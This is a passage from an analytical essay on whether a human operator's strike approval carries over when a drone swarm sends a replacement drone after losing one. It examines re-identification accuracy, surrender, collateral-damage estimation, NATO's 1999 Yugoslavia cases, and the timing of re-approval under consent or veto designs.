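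| Time since the last sighting | Farthest distance at 40 km/h | Area to search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.7 km | 1.4 km² |
| 7 minutes | 4.7 km | 68 km² |
| 20 minutes | 13.3 km | 559 km² |

These are upper limits. Rivers and hills block some directions, and a vehicle that has to stay on one road could only be somewhere along 9.3 km of it. The vehicle may also have stopped after a few hundred metres.

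Suppose the circle contains the approved launcher and three others of the same model. If the replacement drone is equally likely to find any of the four first, and attacks the first one it finds, it has a one in four chance of striking the approved launcher, even if its software recognises the model perfectly.

Striking one of the other three launchers might still be lawful. Norway's manual requires that the object is more likely than not a lawful target, and France's requires reasonable certainty that it is a valid military objective. All four launchers could meet either standard. But nobody approved a strike on the other three, one of which may stand beside houses that no one has assessed, and the approved launcher would remain a threat to the helicopters. According to Sari, the US law-of-war manual also directs attackers to confirm that the object is the intended target. "Any launcher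 of this model" is not a specific target group under Directive 3000.09 either.

Software can also try to recognise an individual vehicle by its appearance, which researchers call re-identification. In the usual test, the software receives a picture of one vehicle and ranks stored pictures by their similarity to it. Researchers then count how often the top-ranked picture shows the same vehicle.

In *Benchmarking UAV-based Vehicle Re-Identification under Simulated Weather Conditions*, Tran and Nguyen (2026) ran this test on drone pictures of traffic. On a set of 2,208 vehicles, their best method ranked the right vehicle first 89.4% of the time in clear conditions, 84.1% in simulated fog, and 70.9% in simulated rain. The weakest method got 73.0% in clear conditions and 56.3% in rain. They trained each method on pictures with the same simulated weather as the test, so software not trained on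 pictures of rain might do worse.

Even the best method was wrong about one time in ten in good weather and nearly three times in ten in rain. These figures understate the errors a replacement drone would make, because the right vehicle was always in the stored set. On a battlefield the launcher may have left the area, and software that only ranks candidates will still rank some other vehicle first. Launchers from one factory in the same paint may also be almost identical, whereas ordinary cars differ in colour and trim.

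In *VisDrone-ReID*, Bilbis, Baisa and Jayavel (2026) built a larger set, with 9,516 people and vehicles in about 150,000 images. The four methods they tested ranked a correct picture first about 90 to 92% of the time. But each person or vehicle appears in only one clip from one drone, and the pictures are only ten frames apart, so the software could often succeed by finding a picture taken a moment earlier from almost the same angle.

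Their other measure, mean average precision, is high only when a method ranks every picture of the object near the top, including the less similar ones. The methods scored only 59 to 71% on it. A drone that arrives from the east, seven minutes after another drone filmed the launcher from the north, will have one of the less similar pictures. This suggests that re-identification between two drones would be less reliable than the 90% figure implies, though Bilbis and colleagues did not test it directly.

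A change in height can also make matching much less accurate. *Rethinking Air-Ground Collaboration* (2026) reports that, when matching aerial with ground-level views, the top-ranked match was correct 36.0% of the time with the drone at 10 metres but only 15.9% at 15 metres. Matching two aerial views should be easier, so this is only a rough indication of the difficulty a replacement drone would have on a different flight path.

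No published test seems to have required a second drone to re-identify a military vehicle after several minutes without observation. For now, a close match in appearance is reasonable supporting evidence when the position also fits, but after a seven-minute gap it is too weak on its own to show that the vehicle is the approved one.

### Tanks that scatter

In July 2026, Tan described a harder case. A brigade launches a drone swarm against a "particular formation of enemy tanks" that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. The formation seems to meet the Directive's definition of a specific target group. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have split up to seek cover.

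Tan doubts that the swarm is then allowed to search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, even if it stays within its assigned area. He says this would "arguably break the chain of human judgment" behind the original selection. He also says that if the swarm then broke the law of war, it is unclear whether or how the commander who approved the first strike could be held responsible. He wants the Pentagon to clarify how tightly bound a specific target group must be. The swarm in his example has lost no drones, but the same question would arise if a replacement were sent to one of the tanks, probably after a longer gap.

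The best argument for letting the swarm continue is that the operator selected the tanks, not their arrangement on the ground, and they are still the same tanks under the trees. Crews that expect an attack usually scatter, so a commander who approves a strike on a formation can foresee that it will break up. If scattering ended the approval, an enemy could escape any strike on a group by driving in different directions. Enemy tanks are also military objectives by nature, so hitting one that wasn't in the formation would be a much less serious mistake than hitting a bus.

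On the other hand, the operator could pick out these tanks only by their formation. Once that has broken up, nothing about a single tank shows that it belonged to the formation. In Ukraine, where both armies use Soviet-designed tanks, recognising the model doesn't even show whose tank it is. A swarm that looks for any tank in the area has only a target type and a boundary to go on, and it chooses the individual targets itself, as an autonomous weapon does. The Yugoslav war-crimes tribunal rejected a similar shortcut in the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general convicted over the siege of Sarajevo. Its appeals judges refused to accept that the character of a zone made attacks there lawful.

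The existing precedent is also narrower than it looks. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) describes munitions that release smaller ones as designed for groups of "concentrated targets". The CBU-105's skeets, for example, cover about 0.07 square km. Tanks that scattered at 40 km/h as soon as the reconnaissance aircraft saw them could be anywhere in 559 square km after 20 minutes. If they scattered only as the swarm came into view, the area would be far smaller and the comparison with the CBU-105 much fairer.

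The argument against continuing is stronger for tanks that the swarm finds by searching, but it doesn't apply to tanks that a drone kept in view as the formation broke up. If one drone followed four of the ten tanks into a wood, its tracking links those four to the approved group, and a surviving drone can take over any of them without doubt about whether it is the same tank. Nobody can make that link for the other six. A commander could instead approve strikes on any enemy tank in the valley for the next half hour. That might be lawful, but it would be a different approval, one for using the swarm as an autonomous weapon.

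### Surrender and wounds

Approval to strike people can become invalid even when the second drone finds the same people. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks on anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or whom wounds or sickness have left unconscious or otherwise unable to fight, as long as that person commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape. The rule applies when the attacker recognises that a person is in this condition, or should recognise it in the circumstances. Customary law contains the same protection. If an operator approves a strike on a mortar crew at 10:00 and the crew is standing with its hands up at 10:07, the approval no longer permits the strike.

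The target is more likely to have changed after a reassignment than after an ordinary delay, because it is already in a fight. Other drones in the raid may have struck nearby while the replacement was on its way, and people who were firing when the operator approved the strike may now be wounded or trying to surrender.

The rules on identity are also stricter. Norway's manual, as Sari reports, requires attackers to re-identify a person they have lost sight of or whose location is in doubt. Software does this badly from a distance. *VReID-XFD* (2026) reports the results of a challenge in re-identifying people filmed from extremely far away. The best entry at matching one drone's video with another's ranked the right person first only 25.4% of the time. A replacement drone that relies only on such a match will usually have the wrong person.

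Even perfect re-identification would not show whether the person had surrendered. The Harpy can break off its attack when a radar stops transmitting because it homes on the signal. Raised hands are harder to detect than a lost signal, and from the air a wounded gunner lying beside a mortar may look much like one taking cover. So approval to strike a person shouldn't carry over after a gap in observation unless someone has looked at that person again. This holds on the target view too, because a person who has surrendered is no longer a target.

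Vehicles combine both problems. If a tank's crew climbs out and surrenders, the tank remains a military objective, and the operator's approval to destroy it may well stand. But the crew is now protected, and a drone that recognises only tanks will treat the vehicle as it did before the crew surrendered.

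## How a new time, direction or weapon changes the expected harm to civilians

Even if the replacement drone finds the right launcher and the launcher is still a lawful target, the new strike may put more civilians at risk than the one the operator approved. On the target view, the added risk doesn't end the approval, though the law may still forbid the strike. On the attack view, it can require a new decision. A conditional approval lapses if the expected harm exceeds its limit. The disagreement matters little if the differences in expected harm are small, so it helps to know how armed forces measure them.

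### How staff estimate the harm

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) explains in detail how American staff estimate collateral damage. The Pentagon has since replaced this edition, and a course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cites a July 2024 edition, so some details may have changed. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) lists the 2018 edition among its related documents, which suggests that allied methods are similar.

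Staff first check that they have identified the target. Then they ask whether any civilians or protected objects are within range of the weapon's effects, and whether a different weapon or way of using it would spare them and still achieve the strike's aim. If no alternative would, they estimate the casualties, and ask whether the harm would be excessive and whether a more senior officer has to decide.

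Staff work through up to five levels of analysis. At each of the first four, they draw a circle around the target and look for civilian objects inside it. In the first three levels, a person standing unprotected in the open outside that circle has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. If the circle contains nothing civilian, the result is "low" and the analysis can stop. Otherwise staff go on to the next level, where the circle is usually smaller because they have committed to a more specific weapon and way of using it.

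The instruction doesn't mention reassignment. The last column below applies the instruction's rules for guided weapons to a replacement drone, assuming the drone's warhead appears in the reference tables.

| Level | What a "low" result commits the force to | Replacements the result would still cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost nothing | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | A precision-guided weapon | Another precision-guided weapon of the same broad type |
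| 3 | A particular warhead, sometimes with a fuze setting | The same warhead, or one with a smaller radius, used the same way |
| 4 | A particular warhead and fuze setting | As at level 3 |
| 5 | The weapon analysed and, where necessary, a time of day | The same weapon, at a time when the estimate was acceptable |

Staff would rate a launcher alone in a large empty field "low" at level 1, meaning that almost no conventional weapon would endanger civilians there. A heavier warhead from another direction wouldn't change that judgement, so the target view works well in such cases. If the launcher were beside a school, staff would have to go to a higher level, and the result would hold only for the warhead they analysed or a less harmful one.

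At level 5, staff calculate the expected casualties for each building or outdoor area within the weapon's reach:

$$\text{casualties} = \frac{\text{affected area}}{1{,}000} \times \text{people per 1,000 units of area} \times \text{casualty factor}$$

The casualty factor is 1 for people outdoors and 0.25 for people in a building that only the outer half of the circle touches. Staff add up the results and round up to a whole number. They take the number of people from tables for each region and building type, with separate entries for day, night and special events.

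This result also determines whether the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Under the 2015 instruction, the decision went to them if the estimates for all times of day exceeded the theatre's cutoff value for civilian casualties, unless they had delegated it. If only the daytime estimate exceeded the cutoff, staff marked the target "Night attack only".

According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon removed the cutoff value from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski, Washington director of Human Rights Watch, told the publication that without such a value nothing forces officers to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable. Swarm software would also lack a standard number to check a replacement drone's strike against, so a commander would have to supply one.

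Who must approve a strike can also depend on which country's weapon is used. The Joint Staff's 2009 briefing *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* explains that in Afghanistan, American rules of engagement applied to American weapons and other rules to allied ones. There, an American drone that took over a British drone's target would have needed approval under different rules, even if the expected harm was the same.

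### When one of the inputs changes

The Joint Chiefs of Staff call these estimates "perishable". A casualty estimate refined with current information about the area remains valid only while staff maintain positive identification of the target and their knowledge of people's daily routines. A gap in observation can therefore invalidate the estimate of harm, as well as raise doubt about whether the launcher is the same one.

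The rule for moving targets is the closest thing to a rule about delay. Staff must consider how far the target will be from the nearest civilian object when the weapon detonates, not when someone approves the strike. They must allow for the target's speed, the weapon's flight time and the time between clearance and launch. Reassignment adds to the delay. In seven more minutes, a launcher driving at 40 km/h could reach a village 4.7 km away, so a "low" result would be hard to justify except in very sparsely populated areas.

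A new direction has less effect on the estimate. For guided weapons, the Joint Chiefs treat the direction of approach as an optional recommendation. If enemy defences make it impractical, local policy and rules of engagement determine whether the force ignores the recommendation, replans the strike, uses another means or aborts. An American officer could therefore argue that an approach from the east doesn't invalidate the estimate for the launcher. But if the commander accepted the risk because the drone would come from the north, that direction was part of the reason for the approval, even if it was formally only a recommendation.

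A seven-minute delay may not change the estimate. The tables distinguish day from night, and 10:00 and 10:07 are both day. Staff would see a difference only if they knew the school's timetable or treated the morning break as a special event. Even if they didn't, the daytime figure for the school may already assume a full playground, because the tables use maximum densities. But the method leaves out civilians whose presence staff can't predict with reasonable certainty, such as pedestrians and people in passing cars, so both estimates would omit any who gather near the launcher between 10:00 and 10:07.

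Under time pressure, an aircrew or an observer on the ground can make a quick spoken estimate of the expected harm to civilians. The Joint Chiefs describe this as a degraded version of the method that carries more risk. The estimate also depends on someone who can see the target area or has recent information about it, and a swarm that has lost its radio link may have nobody to ask.

The Joint Chiefs write that the method for estimating civilian harm neither limits nor adds to a commander's legal obligations, and that other factors may outweigh the estimate. France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), also treats the estimate as an aid to decisions rather than a restrictive framework. An outdated estimate therefore doesn't by itself make a strike unlawful, but a commander who knew the facts had changed and still relied on one would have difficulty showing that the precautions were adequate.

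### The harm from the replacement drone

In the worked example, the launcher's drone was due at 10:00 and the truck's drone can arrive at 10:07. Suppose the school's morning break starts at 10:05. The figures are invented, and areas are in square metres, whereas the American tables use square feet.

The first drone's light warhead affects 700 square metres of open ground, where staff expect 0.5 people per 1,000 square metres. Everyone is outdoors, so the casualty factor is 1 and the estimate is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 casualties, or about one for every three such strikes. The replacement's heavier warhead affects 1,300 square metres, and staff would expect 2 people per 1,000 square metres by the time it arrives. The estimate is then 1.3 × 2 = 2.6 casualties, about 7.4 times as many.

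| Expected casualties | At 10:00 (0.5 people per 1,000 m²) | At 10:07 (2 people per 1,000 m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Light warhead (700 m²) | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| Heavy warhead (1,300 m²) | 0.65 | 2.6 |

The delay multiplies the expected harm by 4, and the heavy warhead multiplies it by 1.86. Switching to a light warhead would undo only about half of the increase, because it would still be expected to cause 1.4 casualties at 10:07. If the strike were not urgent, waiting until the children went back inside would reduce the expected harm more.

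The American method requires rounding up, so 0.35 becomes 1 and 2.6 becomes 3. An officer with a cutoff of 1 could approve the first strike but not the second, while an officer with a cutoff of 5 could approve both. Even then, the second strike needs its own estimate, because the result for the first covers only the light warhead or a less harmful one.

Staff could have made the approval less sensitive to delay by assuming from the start that children would be outside. The first estimate would then have been 1.4 at any time of the morning, and a commander who accepted it would also have accepted a late strike with the same warhead. But the commander might then have refused a strike at 10:00 that would have harmed nobody.

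The rise in expected harm from 0.35 to 2.6 might not make the strike disproportionate, since a commander could reasonably accept three civilian casualties to destroy a launcher that was about to fire on helicopters full of soldiers. But the duty to minimise harm still applies, and the swarm may have a less harmful option. In the variant where one of the radar's drones can reach the launcher with a light warhead at 10:04, it arrives before the break, so the expected harm is again 0.35. A commander who had seen both figures would not send the truck's drone without a strong reason.

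### A weapon that overshoots

The discussion so far assumes that the drone hits its target. According to the Joint Chiefs, unguided weapons that miss mostly land beyond or short of the target along the line of flight. Guided weapons miss less often, but if one overshoots, its direction of approach determines who could be hit.

Suppose the school playground is 40 metres west of the launcher, with an empty field to the south. A drone from the north that overshoots lands in the field, while one from the east lands in the playground. During the break there are 20 children per 1,000 square metres there, so the heavy warhead would be expected to injure or kill 26 of them. If one drone in twenty overshoots by 40 metres, the expected harm from each direction is:

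$$\text{north: } 0.95 \times 2.6 + 0.05 \times 0 \approx 2.5 \qquad \text{east: } 0.95 \times 2.6 + 0.05 \times 26 \approx 3.8$$

The approach from the east is about 50% more dangerous than the other. At 10:00 the playground would have been empty and the two directions about equally dangerous, so whoever approved the strike at that hour may have had no reason to specify a direction. Time and direction have to be assessed together because the danger of each direction depends on the time.

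The average also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. An approach from the east carries a one in twenty chance of 26 casualties, and a commander might refuse that risk even if an average of 3.8 were acceptable.

The American radius includes an allowance for ordinary inaccuracy but not for malfunctions or unknown delivery errors. The *Final Report to the Prosecutor*, a committee's review of NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, mentions two such misses from Human Rights Watch's research. A bomb aimed at a barracks in Aleksinac fell short, killing 10 civilians and wounding 30. In Novi Pazar, five of six munitions hit a barracks and the sixth went astray, killing 11 civilians and wounding 23.

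### A launcher without its radar

The advantage of a strike can change as well as the harm. In the worked example, two drones are attacking the radar, with a 91% chance of destroying it. Suppose the launcher needs that radar to aim its missiles and both drones arrive before 10:07. If they destroy the radar, the launcher no longer threatens the helicopters, but it is still worth destroying because the enemy could later connect it to another radar. Suppose planners would value the launcher at 6 with the radar and 1 without it.

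Before anyone knows how the attack on the radar went, the launcher's expected value is 0.91 × 1 + 0.09 × 6 = 1.45. Sending the truck's drone to the launcher adds 0.7 × 1.45, or about 1.0, while leaving it on the truck adds 1.4. Software that took the radar into account would therefore not reassign the drone.

The standard formula adds up the value of each target separately, so it can't make one target's value depend on what happens to another. The launcher's value would stay at 6 until a planner or other software lowered it. Repeating the calculation in rounds would remove a destroyed radar from the list without changing the launcher's value.

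The tribunal committee took the view that a target's military worth depends on the circumstances at the time. A launcher without a radar remains a military objective by nature, so the question is whether the harm is proportionate. The expected harm has risen from 0.35 to 2.6 while the launcher's value has fallen from 6 to 1.45, so the harm for each unit of value is about 30 times what it was. Planners' scores do not measure legal advantage, but a judgement that the first strike was proportionate still gives very little indication of whether the second is.

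Treating the whole raid as one attack doesn't avoid the problem. If the radar is gone, striking the launcher adds little to the raid's total advantage but adds 2.6 casualties to its total harm.

The military advantage of a strike can also grow. If both drones miss the radar, the launcher still works and the helicopters are closer, so a commander might accept more harm to civilians than before. The committee also accepted that commanders choosing weapons may consider their remaining stocks, the timeliness of the attack and the risk to their own forces. A commander with only heavy warheads left might therefore be entitled to use one. If a drone received the result of the radar strike before committing to its own attack, the commander could set different limits for these cases.

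### The second bomb at Grdelica

On 12 April 1999, a NATO aircraft released a guided bomb at a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. NATO said the bridge was on a supply route for Serb forces in Kosovo. A passenger train was approaching, and the person controlling the bomb saw movement on the bridge only at the last instant, too late to divert the bomb, which cut one of the carriages in half.

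The bridge was still standing. The controller chose a new aim point at the end opposite where the train had come from and released a second bomb. By then the train had slid forward, and smoke and cloud covered the bridge. This bomb also hit part of the train. The committee put the death toll at ten or more, while Human Rights Watch (2000) counted 20 dead.

The committee regarded the bridge as a legitimate military objective and found that nobody had targeted the train deliberately. A German researcher, Ekkehard Wenz, had argued that the controller had longer to react than NATO claimed. The committee replied that even on his estimate the time was probably less than seven or eight seconds, and it found too little basis for investigating the first bomb. Its members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless in dropping the second bomb, but agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate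 the incident.

Amnesty International's *NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia, “Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?*, which was among the committee's materials, was more critical. In an extract in the ICRC's legal casebook, Amnesty argues that the crew knew the train was on the bridge when they released the second bomb, whether or not smoke hid its exact position. It concludes that the decision appears to have violated the duty to cancel or suspend an attack, unless destroying the bridge at that moment was important enough to justify the harm.

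General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander in Europe, explained that the pilot "believed he still had to accomplish his mission". That is close to the target view, in which the approval still applied because the bridge was an approved target and was still intact. The committee's division over the second bomb shows the weakness of this reasoning. The target hadn't changed, but the crew now knew that there was a train on it, and at least some members thought that releasing another bomb could be reckless even if the bridge was a legitimate target.

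The case provides limited evidence about reassignment. The first bomb failed to achieve its purpose but wasn't lost on the way, and no software chose the second. The same crew controlled both bombs and had a live picture of the bridge, whereas a replacement drone might have no information beyond the first weapon's failure. The committee was also deciding whether to recommend a criminal investigation, which requires more than a breach of the duty of care. It worked from documents, relied heavily on NATO's press statements, and did not visit Yugoslavia. Its report is advice to a prosecutor, not a court's ruling, so it doesn't establish whether the second bomb needed a fresh approval.

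An attack two days later near Djakovica, in Kosovo, was closer to a case of one aircraft replacing another. According to the committee's reconstruction, one aircraft bombed the lead vehicle of a convoy at about 11:10, passed on the coordinates and left to refuel. A second aircraft arrived at about 11:35, and its pilot examined the area before dropping a bomb at 11:48. Other aircraft joined in. At around 13:00 an order suspended the attacks until someone could verify the target. Some of the vehicles belonged to refugees, and 70 to 75 people died.

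The later crews looked again, but from about 15,000 feet, and they also took the vehicles for military ones. The committee found that neither they nor their commanders had been reckless enough to support criminal charges. Likewise, sending a second drone in a swarm for a fresh view of the target reduces the expected harm only if its sensors can detect the civilians.

### How accurate the estimates have been

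No published figure seems to show how often American estimates match the actual harm to civilians. The Pentagon says its process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with data from strikes, according to Defense Daily. Another Defense Daily article quotes an argument for recalibrating the model if the United States is systematically underestimating civilian casualties, but the argument is conditional and includes no error rate.

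The 1999 campaign gives a rough idea of how unevenly strikes harm civilians. NATO released 23,614 air munitions, and about 500 civilians died, or roughly one for every 47 munitions. By the committee's estimate, ten incidents, including the train at Grdelica and the convoy at Djakovica, accounted for between 273 and 317 of the deaths, more than half the total. An average for an ordinary strike would therefore be a poor guide to the worst cases. These figures are also not a test of the current American method, which has changed several times since.

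The Joint Chiefs write in a footnote that feedback from operations indicates most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentified targets. Even a perfect estimate of the harm from striking a launcher is useless if the replacement drone attacks a school bus. Requiring the replacement drone to confirm its target may therefore save more people than spending money and time on refining the harm estimates.

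Comparing two estimates may still be more reliable than trusting either one alone, because the same error can affect both. If the tables give half the true number of people near the launcher, the real figures in the example are 0.7 and 5.2, and the replacement is still 7.4 times as dangerous. The comparison becomes unreliable when the new route or time brings the drone near people whom nobody has looked for, because then the second estimate is too low and the first may not be.

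## Whether a person can be asked again in time

When the replacement drone's strike would endanger more civilians than the one the operator approved, the obvious remedy is to ask a person again. How much the three views on approval differ in practice depends partly on whether an answer can arrive in time and whether a hurried answer involves any judgement. If an operator approves whatever appears on the screen, asking again only delays the strike.

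### The time budget

An answer is useful only if it arrives before the last abort point, the latest moment at which anyone can still call off the strike. Before then, the request has to reach the operator and wait behind any others, the operator has to decide, and the answer has to reach the drone.

$$t_{\text{request}} + t_{\text{queue}} + t_{\text{decision}} + t_{\text{answer}} \le T$$

Here $T$ is the time from sending the request to the last abort point. The National Academies' *C4ISR for Future Naval Strike Groups* (2006), a report on the US Navy's command and surveillance networks, similarly counts the time needed to share information and reach a decision as part of the time a force takes to act. It warns that the information becomes outdated during that time.

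Suppose the defenders shoot down five drones almost at once, the software proposes five replacements, and a single operator needs 20 seconds to judge each one. Ignoring message delays, the operator answers after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. If the fifth request concerns a drone that was 90 seconds from its last abort point when the requests arrived, the answer comes ten seconds too late.

If the other four drones have more time, the software can solve this by moving the most urgent request to the top of the list. If all five are 90 seconds from their last abort points, the operator can make only four decisions in time, whatever the order. With a message delay of six seconds each way, the fourth answer also arrives too late, after 92 seconds. With a second operator, one would handle three requests and the other two, and both would finish within a minute.

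Decisions also vary in length. Suppose each takes 20 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, and the times are independent. Four decisions then take 80 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 20 seconds. Although that average is under 90 seconds, the fourth answer comes within 90 seconds only about 69% of the time.

The software could instead show the operator one revised plan covering all five strikes, much as Lockheed Martin's 2025 demonstration let an operator choose among complete plans. If the operator judges the whole plan in 60 seconds, the decision arrives in time for all five strikes. But that leaves an average of 12 seconds per strike, and a heavy warhead next to a school is easier to overlook in a list of five.

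An approval can also come too early and expire before it is needed. In the coastal-defence simulation by Borghoff and colleagues, human authorisation expired after 15 seconds. If approvals in this example lasted as long, only those given between 75 and 90 seconds would still be valid at the last abort point, and an operator who needs 20 seconds per decision could give just one in that window. Longer-lasting approvals would shorten the queue but rest on older information.

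The launcher in the worked example is a much easier case. Suppose the defenders shot down its drone at 9:59. The truck's drone arrives at 10:07, and if its last abort point is 20 seconds before impact, that leaves 460 seconds to ask, enough for 23 decisions of 20 seconds each.

A longer delay before another drone can strike makes the original approval more doubtful, but it also gives more time to ask the person again. If an identical drone is ten seconds behind the lost one, there is no time to ask, but usually little has changed. The hard cases combine a short delay with a large change, such as when the nearest surviving drone is 40 seconds away and carries a much heavier warhead.

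Decisions that go up to the Secretary of Defense or the President also use up the available time, because the request has to wait for more than one person. This happens when the expected harm has risen most.

### How long operators took

Twenty seconds is an assumption, and one experiment suggests it may be optimistic. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. Nine of the 12 were reserve officer trainees or serving officers, and nine had some piloting experience. Each person completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13.

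Mary Cummings, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Paul Mitchell measured three delays in operators' responses to drones that needed help. Operators took an average of 81.5 seconds to send a solution after selecting a drone. A drone waited an average of 35 seconds while the operator dealt with another drone's problem, and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed that it needed help.

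At 81.5 seconds per decision, an operator with five requests and 90 seconds would typically answer one. In the launcher example, 460 seconds would be enough to answer all five. But these figures don't apply directly to a real raid. The operators were solving planning problems, which should take longer than saying yes or no, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time. Cummings and Mitchell also caution that the results may not generalise because there were so few participants. They don't describe an operator approving a replacement for a lost drone.

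The most useful finding for reassignment is that unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Software can announce a request with a box or a sound, which should shorten this delay. But a time budget that starts when the operator opens the request leaves out the time taken to notice it, which may be the longest part of the wait.

Operators in the simulation could also ask a superior to postpone a strike. The designers set the chance of agreement at nearly 100% for a request made 15 minutes ahead and at zero when the deadline was imminent, because they expected real commands to behave that way. If this assumption is right, a request for higher approval made in the last minute would almost always be refused.

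### Losing the link as well as the drone

All these calculations assume that the messages get through. In a July 2026 article for the Lieber Institute, Burak Oktenli cites analysts at the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum who have documented a steady move towards autonomy on board drones in Ukraine, as electronic warfare cuts the connection between drone and operator. He adds that both Ukrainian and Russian systems are doing more of their own targeting and final guidance.

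Oktenli's account is second-hand and gives no figures for how often links fail, but it suggests why re-approval is hard to rely on in this war. If designers are moving functions onto the drone because the operator often can't reach it, a request for a new decision will fail under the same conditions.

The link is probably also worse than average when a swarm loses a drone, because defenders tend to put jammers and guns around the same targets. As an invented example, suppose 100 drones fly. Thirty go through heavy defences, where the link works 20% of the time and half the drones are lost. The other 70 meet light defences, where the link works 95% of the time and a tenth are lost.

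Across all 100 drones, the link works 72.5% of the time. But 15 of the 22 losses happen under heavy defences. If each replacement flies into the same conditions as the drone it replaces, the chance of a working link is:

$$\frac{15 \times 0.20 + 7 \times 0.95}{22} \approx 0.44$$

A commander who plans on the overall figure would expect to be able to ask about nearly three in four reassignments, but could actually ask about fewer than half. Trials that measure the link on flights without losses would lead to the same overestimate.

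If nobody can be asked during the flight, approval of the target is the only human decision available, which gives supporters of the target view a strong practical argument. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 fits this argument because its rule for lost communications ruled out only new targets. Supporters of the attack view can reply that the commander chose to send a swarm into heavy jamming and chose how many drones each operator would supervise. Those choices partly determine whether anyone can be asked in flight, so the fact that nobody can be asked doesn't settle what the commander should have done before launch.

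A link can also fail partly, carrying a short text but not video. The operator can then read the request and weigh the new arrival time and warhead, but can't see whether anyone is standing near the launcher.

### When nobody answers

If no answer comes by the last abort point, the drone can continue with the strike, wait, or abort. Silence doesn't show which of these the operator would want. The request may never have arrived, the operator may be busy or still thinking, or the answer may have been lost. A drone that continues without an answer could therefore carry out a strike the operator had refused.

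The consequences of waiting or aborting depend on the target. In the launcher example, the heavier warhead is expected to cause 2.6 casualties if it strikes during the school's morning break. Suppose the break ends at 10:20, when the expected number of people near the launcher returns to its earlier level and the casualty estimate drops to 0.65. The drone can circle until 10:22, but there is a one in five chance that the defenders shoot it down while it circles. If it aborts at once, it can still strike the truck.

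| What the drone does | Expected value to the mission | Expected casualties near the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at 10:07 without an answer | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Waits, and receives approval after 10:20 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Waits, and never receives an answer | 0 | 0 |
| Aborts at once and returns to the truck | 1.4 | 0 |

The values are the planners' scores from the worked example, and the casualty figures leave out any harm expected from the truck strike. Waiting looks attractive if an answer eventually comes, because it gives up a fifth of the value and avoids about four-fifths of the harm. If no answer comes, the raid hits neither the launcher nor the truck.

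Waiting can't be the final default, because the drone will run out of fuel and need another instruction. The scores also leave out what the launcher does in the meantime. If the helicopters are within the launcher's range, its crew has 13 more minutes to fire while the drone circles. Waiting suits a bridge or an empty command post much better than a weapon that is about to be used.

In a 2015 test, a US Navy Tomahawk cruise missile photographed an area and then changed target in flight, according to Shephard Media's *Raytheon demonstrates Tomahawk re-targeting* (2015), which relays the manufacturer's account. Microwave Journal's *US Navy, Raytheon demonstrate network enabled Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight* adds that the missile circled while it awaited instructions, and that controllers in Bahrain gave it a new aim point on an island off southern California. The distance evidently did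 not prevent them from redirecting it, but the test took place on the Navy's own range, and neither account mentions jamming.

The precedent for continuing is the missile that nobody can call back after launch, such as the cruise missiles of the 1991 Gulf War that the U.S. Naval Institute (1992) described. This comparison is again weak, because a reassignment involves a new choice of weapon and route.

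The case for continuing also depends on how often the operator would have said no. If operators would refuse one request in ten, a drone that continues when it gets no answer carries out one unwanted strike for every nine they would have allowed, while a drone that aborts carries out none of the ten. If the software asks for approval of every reassignment, most requests will concern routine substitutions and refusals will be rare. If it asks only when a replacement would break a limit in the original approval, operators would presumably refuse far more often, and aborting when there is no answer becomes the better default.

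Even if operators rarely refuse when asked, that doesn't fully justify continuing when they don't answer, because under the law of war, nine acceptable strikes don't make up for an excessive one. A commander might reasonably choose to continue without an answer if the launcher is in an empty field and to abort if it is beside a school, so a single default for the whole raid would be wrong in one of these cases.

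### Consent and veto

The default is closely tied to how the software asks for approval. Under what engineers call management by consent, the software does nothing until a person says yes. Under management by exception, it announces what it is about to do and proceeds unless a person objects within a set time.

The difference is greatest on a bad link. Suppose each message has an 80% chance of getting through and the operator always answers correctly and in time. Under consent, a strike goes ahead only if both the request and the answer arrive, which happens 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Under veto, an unwanted strike is stopped only if both the notice and the objection arrive, so it goes ahead 36% of the time.

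| | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes the operator would allow | 64% go ahead | All go ahead |
| Strikes the operator would refuse | None go ahead | 36% go ahead |

If the link fails completely, no strike goes ahead under consent and every strike does under veto.

Designers could make the veto safer by starting the countdown only after the operator's console confirms that the notice arrived. An unwanted strike would then go ahead only if the notice and the confirmation got through but the objection didn't, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 13%. But the strikes the operator wants would also need that confirmation, so only 64% of them would go ahead, the same share as under consent. The operator still wouldn't have to answer every request, but the veto would no longer do better than consent on a poor link.

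Experiments don't clearly favour consent or veto. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviews studies in which one person controlled several vehicles. In experiments by Ruff and colleagues with up to four drones, operators understood the situation better, scored higher and trusted the system more under consent than under veto. Cummings found in other work that performance under consent could fall sharply as the workload grew, and that a veto could improve how tasks were scheduled and carried out across several drones.

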